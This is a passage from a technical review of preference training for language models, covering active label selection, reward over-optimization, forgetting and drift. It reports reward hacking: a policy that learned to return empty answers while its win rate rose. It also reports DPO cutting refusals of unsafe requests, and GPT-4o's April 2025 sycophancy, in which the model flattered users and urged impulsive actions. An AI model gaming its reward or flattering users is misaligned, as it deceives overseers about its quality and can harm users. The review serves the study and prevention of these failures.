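| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
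| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 settings. It led in all six settings with GPT-5 models as labellers, by 3 to 19 points. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where win rates varied by only about a point between runs of the same method, so selection clearly lowered the win rate. On UltraFeedback, training on 10,000 selected labels produced almost no improvement as judged by the three GPT-5 labellers, which preferred the trained policy to its starting point between 49% and 52% of the time.

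Selection led in the other ten settings. In six of them, random choice lost more than 9 points of accuracy on average, a sign that at least one run had failed. In the remaining four, selection's lead was at most 2 points. Its apparent advantage in win rate therefore comes almost entirely from settings where some random runs failed.

With GPT-5-mini labels on harmlessness, selection gave benchmark accuracy 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than random choice for all three models. Perhaps the selected pairs changed the policy less, which would also explain the lower win rates. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, could test this.

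### Does selection prevent breakdowns?

The large accuracy losses vary greatly between runs. For Gemma-2B with Beaver's labels, random choice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would give these figures if one lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. Most of the other large losses fit the same pattern.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make training more stable in fragile settings, at least for weaker models. The harmlessness results support this, since random choice had three large average losses and selection had none. On UltraFeedback, however, each method had three such losses. With DeBERTa's labels, selection damaged Llama-3.2-3B, while random choice improved it slightly.

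If each large loss reflects one failed run, random choice had six failures and selection had three. Nine coin flips would split at least this unevenly about half the time. Qwen3-1.7B's loss with DeBERTa's harmlessness labels is smaller but more consistent, at 5.3 points with random choice and 2.1 with selection. Selection may therefore reduce some kinds of damage, but three runs per setting are too few to show that it prevents rare failures.

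### A winning policy that answers nothing

In one run with labels from Beaver, Gemma-2B learned to return empty responses. The team checked its answers to 16 prompts during training. At the start, the answers averaged 206 characters and none was empty. Ten were empty by step 200, 15 by step 300, and all 16 from step 500 onwards, yet the model's win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. The paper does not report which method chose the pairs.

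An empty response contains nothing harmful, so a safety reward model may score it above an imperfect answer. The policy had learned to produce what Beaver scored highly, and this raised the win rate because Beaver was also the judge. A high win rate from the training labeller shows only that the policy has learned to score well with that labeller, so the assistant can still be useless even after a large improvement.

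In other failures, the output had nothing to do with the prompt. After training with DeBERTa's labels, Llama-3.2-3B was asked what naphthalene does and responded with a remark about a presidential election.

The judge's win rates do sometimes reflect the damage. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on selected UltraFeedback pairs with DeBERTa's labels, the win rate averaged 43.9% with a wide spread, which would fit two runs near 64% and one near 5%. But when Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with Skywork's labels, all the win rates stayed close to 53%, although the accuracy figures suggest that one run lost about 29 points.

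Benchmark accuracy can also fail to reveal a breakdown. These benchmarks usually compare the probabilities a model gives to a list of possible answers, without asking it to write a response. A policy that always stops immediately when answering users could therefore still rank the options correctly. Checking the length of a few ordinary responses would reveal this failure with almost no effort.

### What the extra computing buys

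Oh and colleagues timed one training cycle, which includes generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, a cycle took 8.95 seconds with random choice and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long. Their settings imply about 64 labels per cycle, so a full run of 10,000 labels would need about 156 cycles. That would take 23 minutes with random choice and just under eight hours with active selection.

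Whether this is expensive depends on the price of a label. Suppose random choice needs $m$ labels to reach some level of quality and selection needs $n$. Let $c$ be the price of a label, and let $r$ and $a$ be the computing costs per label with random choice and active selection. Selection is cheaper if $n(c+a)<m(c+r)$, or equivalently if the share of labels it saves satisfies

$$1-\frac{n}{m}>\frac{a-r}{c+a}.$$

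At an assumed GPU price of $3 an hour, $r$ is about 0.012 cents and $a$ about 0.236 cents. The label prices below are also assumptions:

| Source of labels | Price per label | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, treated as free | 0 | 95% |
| Inexpensive AI judge | 0.1 cents | 67% |
| More expensive AI judge | 1 cent | 18% |
| Crowdworker | 50 cents | 0.45% |
| Specialist | $50 | 0.004% |

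When labels are almost free, selection has to cut the number needed about twentyfold to recover its computing cost. When specialists do the labeling, the extra computing for 10,000 labels costs about $22, less than one label. Even if GPUs cost ten times as much, selection would need to save only about five labels in 10,000 to break even.

The calculation assumes that selection reaches the same quality with fewer labels, but in most of these settings it did not. Low computing costs don't make a rule worthwhile if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. A bad rule also costs more when labels are expensive. At $50 a label, a rule that needs 10% more labels than random choice adds $50,000 to a $500,000 budget. A team that pays specialists can therefore ignore the GPU bill, but it needs good evidence that the rule works before relying on it.

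The twentyfold slowdown is also specific to this rule and its implementation. The rule requires responses from a pool of prompts before it can select which ones to label. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, the policy generates 16 responses per prompt whether the algorithm chooses a pair at random or by uncertainty. Selection adds only the computation for training the small ensemble and running its predictions.

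AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, falls in between. It saved about 1,200 outside labels for each extra GPU-hour, so at the same assumed price of $3 an hour, it saves money if a label costs more than about a quarter of a cent.

AERO can outperform online DPO even when labels are free. After about 12 GPU-hours per run for each method, AERO had a higher win rate, as judged by the reward model that supplied the labels. Part of this gain comes from the pairs that AERO labels itself, so it is not all due to selection.

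### Other comparisons with random choice

Several other recent experiments include a random baseline, with mixed results. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares random choice on reasoning tasks with selection by entropy, by preference certainty and by both together. An outside labeller supplied the preferences for the selected pairs. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved by one of the two base models.

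| Selection rule | GSM8K (school maths), after four rounds | MATH (competition maths), after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Random | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| Entropy | 36.6% | 11.2% |
| Preference certainty | 37.3% | 11.0% |
| Both | 39.4% | 11.3% |

The combined rule beat random choice by almost 5 points on GSM8K, but on MATH, random choice did as well as any of the three rules in the first round. Signals from the policy itself can therefore help, perhaps especially on problems with a definite answer.

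Singhal and colleagues compared online DPO without active exploration with COPO, which uses an exploration bonus to push the policy towards unfamiliar responses. They had to adapt COPO to their setting. Both methods received the same number of labels from a reward model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final policies on AlpacaEval 2. COPO scored lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B (12.5% against 12.9%) and Llama-3-8B (38.9% against 40.5%), but higher on Llama-3.2-1B (11.1% against 8.8%). The Qwen difference is within the margin of error, and the Llama-3-8B scores come from single runs.

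A selection rule that does well elsewhere can lose its lead under another judge. SEA needed far fewer labels than online DPO to reach the same AlpacaEval 2 scores. But on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the final Llama-3-8B model trained with SEA scored 15.8, while the one trained with online DPO scored 17.7. The margins of error overlap, but the result doesn't show a benefit from selection.

Whether active selection helps can depend on how a model estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random versions of five methods for learning rewards. It measures how well each method predicted preferences during learning, but does not test a language model policy. Active selection clearly helped a deep ensemble, Laplace and LLMCMC. It did not help Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching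 off parts of a network. PreferenceEKF did better on average with active selection, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an advantage.

### Why large savings can also be real

Oh and colleagues' negative result and the large savings reported elsewhere come from different systems. The table compares their experiment with the DeepMind experiment and SEA.

| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | SEA |
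|---|---|---|---|
| How the policy learns | DPO, with no separate reward model | From a reward model's predictions | DPO, partly on labels from an ensemble |
| Basis for selection | Policy entropy, then DPO reward margin | Disagreement among 100 reward networks | Thompson sampling and disagreement among 20 reward networks |
| Prompts used for training | The most unpredictable | All | All |
| Source of responses | Current policy | Current policy | Current policy |
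| Policy size, in parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion | 9 billion | 1 to 6.9 billion |
| Label budget | 10,000 | 200,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Compared with random choice | Usually no better | Higher win rate | Two to five times fewer labels |

The tenfold reduction in preference data in the DeepMind experiment is for online training plus active selection, relative to offline training. Oh and colleagues trained online with both active selection and random choice, so they tested only the effect of selection, not the part of the reduction that comes from fresh responses.

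The source of the responses, the size of the model and the length of the run are unlikely to explain why selection helped in one experiment and not another. All three systems took responses from the current policy. Model size is a weak explanation because SEA reduced the number of labels needed for policies from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Selection can also help in a short run. In the later tests on Llama-3-8B, SEA matched online DPO's best score with 9,300 labels, fewer than the 10,000 that Oh and colleagues used. None of these experiments shows what would happen with policies of 70 billion parameters or more.

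The choice of selection rule is the best-supported explanation for why active selection sometimes fails to beat random choice. Lin and colleagues saw the entropy-and-margin rule fail on a larger model. Liu and colleagues did too, but their own system, SEA, succeeded under the same conditions. Dueling-bandit rules also failed in an experiment by Melikidze and colleagues when the policy was trained with DPO.

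The role of a separate reward model is less clear. Online training did much worse without one in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, but that experiment tested how the policy learns, not how the algorithm selects pairs. SEA trains its policy with DPO, so selection can work without reinforcement learning against a reward model, although SEA still relies on a reward ensemble. The comparison of uncertainty methods makes it plausible that the ensemble estimates how informative a label would be better than the policy's own entropy does. A direct test would add an ensemble selection rule to the setup of Oh and colleagues and change nothing else.

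Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern models already know so much from pretraining that alignment mainly adjusts their style, and any random sample of their responses contains enough information to do this. The small gains with GPT-5 labels on UltraFeedback fit this account, since even random choice raised the win rate only to between 53% and 58%. The harmlessness results fit less well. Random choice took Qwen3-1.7B to 85%, so the model had plenty to learn, yet active selection still did 19 points worse. SEA and AERO also saved labels on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, which have strong pretraining too. The explanation is still a conjecture, because no experiment varied the strength of pretraining while holding the rest constant.

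The way the rule selects prompts may cause some of the harm. A rule that favours prompts with unpredictable responses trains the policy less on ordinary prompts, whereas random choice preserves the original dataset's mixture. The DeepMind system avoids this because it labels one pair for every prompt. AERO's choice of prompts for outside labelling did better than a random choice, but its policy also trains on most of the other prompts.

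The margin stage could also slow learning later in training, once the policy ranks most large-margin pairs correctly. If the label agrees with the policy, a pair with a margin of 3 gets a DPO weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.38 for a pair with a margin of 0.5. Zhao and Jun's rule avoids pairs whose ranking is already clear, but they did not use it to train a policy. Testing each stage separately in online DPO would show whether the problem lies in the choice of prompts, the choice of pairs or both.

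## How does continued training on few labels change the rest of the model's behaviour?

Training on a small set of labels also changes behaviour that nobody labelled. A policy's real quality can fall if it moves too far from its reference model. In experiments with simulated labellers, policies reached a lower peak quality before this decline when there were fewer comparisons. DPO can make the preferred response less likely, which in one experiment cut a model's refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 33%. Training on a model's own responses seems to preserve existing abilities better than training on responses from elsewhere, but the two main experiments on this rewarded correct answers instead of using human preference labels.

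### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a team trains an assistant to give fuller answers to medical questions. As the answers grow longer, the policy drifts from its reference model. KL divergence measures this drift, some of which is intended.

A fixed reward model can go out of date as the language model's responses change. If the reward model learned from answers of 100 to 300 words, its scores for 800-word answers are extrapolations. The team can detect the problem by labelling some current responses and checking how often the reward model predicts those labels.

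The assistant may also lose abilities, or variety in its answers, that no label addressed. It might get worse at arithmetic, or open every medical answer with the same paragraph. These changes may not affect the reward, so the team will notice them only if it tests for them.

### The over-optimization law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used GPT-3 models at OpenAI to measure how real quality changes as a policy drifts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and scored the results in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels, then trained a policy against one of these smaller models by reinforcement learning.

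The score that the large model gave to the policy's responses followed the law

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the gain peaks where the slope is zero:

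$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*.$$

The gain returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times the distance at which the gain peaks. In runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If quality peaked at step 1,000, the whole gain would be gone by about step 2,700, while the small reward model's scores might still be rising.

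A modest change in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha=1$ and two illustrative values of $\beta$, the law gives:

| | $\beta=0.4$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 20 | 7.4 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 148 | 55 |

A team that found a good stopping point of 20 with the first reward model and reused it with the second would gain 1.12 instead of 1.36.

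DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. The same law fitted them well, although a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well.

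All of these runs trained offline, and in those with loose constraints, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the gaps in coverage described earlier. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little decline with IPO.

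### Why fewer labels bring the peak forward

A reward model trained on fewer comparisons makes more mistakes, and a policy optimized for high scores will reach those mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to higher real scores and less over-optimization, but they could not find a simple formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of labels.

Reward models of every size tested did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating the same labels barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. This rough minimum may not apply to newer models, or to reward ensembles built on an encoder that has already learned from preferences. Das and colleagues trained a useful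 sentiment reward model on 250 selected labels.

A newer result gives the missing formula, at least for a simplified problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat alignment as choosing the best of many responses whose rewards follow a normal distribution. The best of 10 random responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Since $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those. The limit is

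$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. A small $p$ means that labels on one prompt say little about others. The researchers also prove that a well-designed method can come within a constant factor of the limit.

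The formula implies that the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Suppose a team has 3,000 labels instead of 300,000. If every response is relevant to every prompt, the label term falls by 35%, so the allowance should too, and the greatest possible gain falls by 19%. If only one response in a hundred is relevant, the label term falls by 53% and the greatest possible gain by 31%. The greatest possible gain therefore shrinks much less than the number of labels does, but a KL setting tuned on the large dataset would be too loose for the small one.

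To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as labeller and judge, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. Each trained reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses from a fixed model, or reweighted those responses by their scores; the team did not train a policy. The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both fitted far better than $M$ (0.571) or $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803).

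The experiment kept 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the number of prompts, so its smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the loss with the smallest datasets may come from having so few topics. A team with 600 labels would probably spread them over 600 prompts. The theory also assumes that the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the rewards, which excludes active selection. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

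### How fresh labels correct the reward model, and when they come too late

New labels can correct a reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. If the medical assistant's answers have grown to 800 words, the new comparisons will include some in which an 800-word answer loses to a 400-word one. Training the reward model on these comparisons lowers its scores for overlong answers, and the policy goes back to writing shorter ones.

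Gao and colleagues use their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round gains $\frac{d}{k}(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k})$, and adding up the rounds gives

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

In the example with $\beta=0.5$, a single round that continues to a KL divergence of 55 ends with no gain. Switching to a new reward model halfway gives a gain of 2.56 over the same distance, almost twice the most a single round can reach.

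This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which a fixed label budget may not allow. A team that divides 10,000 labels into ten rounds gets 1,000 per round, below the minimum that Gao and colleagues found, so it would also have to keep training on the old labels. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds because it would then predict unlimited gains.

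Even with plentiful fresh labels, a reward model's scores still contain random error. If that error makes up half of the variation in scores, about half of any increase in score is error too, even on familiar responses. Only a more accurate reward model reduces this share.

Labels also come too late if the policy no longer writes anything better. Suppose answers of a sensible length have fallen to 1% of the policy's output. A batch of 64 prompts with 16 responses each would include at least one such answer for about 10 prompts, and a selection rule could choose those answers for comparison. If they have fallen to one in 10,000, there is only a 10% chance of finding one in the batch. The labeller would then compare overlong answers with one another. In the run described earlier, every response became empty, so further comparisons could not provide any training signal and the team would have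 to return to an earlier checkpoint.

New labels from the same source can't correct a fault that the source rewards. For example, a labeller who likes long answers will keep approving them.

### How DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response

DPO trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, but this can happen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

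A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model represents each word with two numbers, for how negative and how mild it is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The model's internal state is also a pair of numbers, and a word's score is the dot product of its pair with the state. To raise "No" above "Never", training moves the state in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1), which is less negative and milder, and this also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

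| Word | Change in score after one unit of movement | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 90% | 18% |
| Never | −4 | 9% | 0.2% |
| Yes | +4 | 1% | 82% |

After training, "No" is 74 times as likely as "Never", up from 10 times, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer. In the real experiment with OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 85% to a low of 1%.

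The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models each write two responses to unsafe requests. An automatic judge labelled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

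The responses came from the models themselves, so on-policy sampling doesn't prevent displacement. It may even increase the risk, because two responses from a well-trained policy are often alike. Repeated sampling should still help repair the damage, because once the policy starts complying with unsafe requests, new pairs will contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

To find the risky pairs, the team adds up a model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, which gives one vector for the preferred response, $s^+$, and one for the rejected response, $s^-$. Its score is

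$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2,$$

and it is high when the two responses are similar. The team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. For the unsafe requests, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, increased refusals. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

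For a team with few labels, this is another reason to avoid near-identical pairs, besides the weak training signal that Melikidze and colleagues found. The team can compute the score for whichever response the label might favour before paying for it. But a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always harmful. Probability may move to a rewording of the same answer, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless when the aim is general helpfulness.

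### Does on-policy training forget less?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of older abilities during new training. In two experiments from 2025, models forgot less when they learned from their own responses.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning on given answers or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the older abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

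The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence fitted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, while measures of how much the weights changed reached at most 0.58. The fit was weaker for the language models, at 0.71. The divergence is useful because a team can compute it without knowing which older abilities to test.

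Training a model on its own responses tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in a short form 30%, and correctly in a long form 10%. If it learns only from its own correct answers, the short and long forms keep their 3-to-1 ratio and end up at 75% and 25%. The new policy has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the old one, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Training on a supervised dataset of only long answers would give a divergence of 2.3 for the same accuracy.

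The experiment also tested whether the benefit came from learning what to avoid. Reinforcement learning that used only correct answers preserved older abilities about as well as reinforcement learning that also used incorrect ones. Training offline with SimPO, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The SimPO test is the closest the experiment came to preference training, but its pairs were ranked by correctness.

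In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety datasets. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model or the starting model. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except in Llama models trained to follow instructions, so the penalty was not the main reason for the reduced forgetting.

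This explanation reverses the common expectation that supervised fine-tuning keeps a model broader than reinforcement learning does. The expectation rests on the fact that fine-tuning penalizes a model for missing any of the target answers, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on a few. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this difference to the source of the samples, which are the target answers in fine-tuning and the policy's own output in reinforcement learning.

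Chen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning using simple bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, learning 90% of the new task reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 64% under fine-tuning and 70% under reinforcement learning. When the model had a separate peak for the new task, fine-tuning still reduced this overlap by 12%, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak case.

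They also found that fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. So a team may not need new responses at every step, which agrees with the earlier results on how often to refresh them.

Neither experiment used human preference labels, which may matter. When the reward is 1 or 0, all correct answers tie, so training can stop at the nearest policy that answers correctly. A preference reward ranks nearly every pair, so training can keep moving the policy towards the highest-scoring response. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, some settings lost about 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average despite on-policy sampling.

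### Loss of variety

A policy can keep its abilities but lose the range of answers it used to give. Under the DPO objective, even weak preferences can cause this. Suppose the reference model gives three good answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Labellers would prefer the first to the last only 55% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy hardly changes the probabilities, which become 44%, 30% and 27%. With $\beta=0.05$, it gives the first answer 90% of the time and the last about 1%.

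With few labels, a difference of 0.2 in reward may be due to chance, so a handful of noisy judgements could make the policy stop producing a good style of answer. Later labels also become less useful as the responses available for comparison become more alike.

There is little direct evidence on whether training on small preference budgets makes a model's answers less varied. The two forgetting experiments measured accuracy, and a model that always solves a problem the same way can score as well as one that knows several methods. The clearest case is still the collapse to empty responses. Most losses of variety would be less obvious, but a team could look for them by sampling several answers to each prompt before and after training and checking whether the answers vary less afterwards.

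### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback from ChatGPT users has already changed behaviour that the feedback did not directly address. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

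In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

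The weight given to such a signal can determine which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer leads by 0.2. If they have a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training will make flattery more common. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

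OpenAI went ahead with the release because the model's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. They therefore shared a known weakness of experiments in which one reward model both provides the labels and scores the policy.

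This case differs from training on a small, selected batch. The ratings came from a product with 500 million weekly users and applied to single responses instead of pairs, and OpenAI did not describe any rule for choosing informative comparisons. OpenAI also changed several other things at the same time. The case still shows that even a large amount of feedback can be narrow. A rating records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, and ten times as many ratings would measure the same thing more precisely. A small batch has the same limitation if every labeller answers one question, such as which response is more helpful.

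### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards against drift differ in how much they slow learning and in what they miss:

| Safeguard | Effect on learning speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the starting model | Limits the total improvement | Harmful changes that need little movement |
| Moving reference | Limits each step but not the total | Slow drift in one direction |
| Mixing in older data | Takes up part of each training batch | Abilities absent from the older data |
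| Held-out ability tests | None, apart from time and computing | Anything the tests leave out |
| Early stopping | None until training stops | Faults that the stopping measure shares |

How much a KL penalty reduces the possible gain depends on the number of labels. In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, halving the KL allowance reduces the possible gain by 29% if the allowance is the limiting factor. If the labels are the limiting factor, a somewhat tighter allowance does not reduce the gain, so a strict penalty sacrifices least for teams with few labels, who most need it. However, a penalty may be no better than stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy's real score depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. A tight constraint can also make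 a policy rely on simple cues. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of DPO's implicit reward when the constraint was tighter.

A moving reference allows faster progress because the policy is not penalized for distance it covered long ago, but small steps add up quickly. If distances $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) add, as Gao and colleagues assume, ten moves in the same direction with a KL divergence of 0.1 each produce a total KL divergence of 10, not 1. They used PPO, which discourages large moves from a recent version of the policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, though they did not know why. Asghari and colleagues used a moving reference for thousands of updates, but also needed their affirmative nudge to prevent a collapse.

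Mixing in older data needs no new labels, but if it makes up a fifth of each batch, the team must process 25% more pairs to train on the same number of new ones. Old preference pairs may do little for the policy because it no longer writes such responses. Examples of abilities the team wants to keep are probably more useful. None of the experiments here measured how much older data is enough.

Ability tests don't slow learning, but small tests can miss real damage. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a 2-point loss could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Testing with people also uses up labels. Holding out 500 of 10,000 leaves 5% fewer for training and is enough to estimate the reward model's accuracy to within about 4 points. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let qualitative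 concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

Early stopping requires a measure independent of the training signal, such as a separate judge or a few held-out human labels. It is especially useful in online training, because the team can stop buying labels once the policy's performance peaks. If that happens after a quarter of the data, the team keeps three quarters of its budget, whereas an offline team would have already paid for all the labels.
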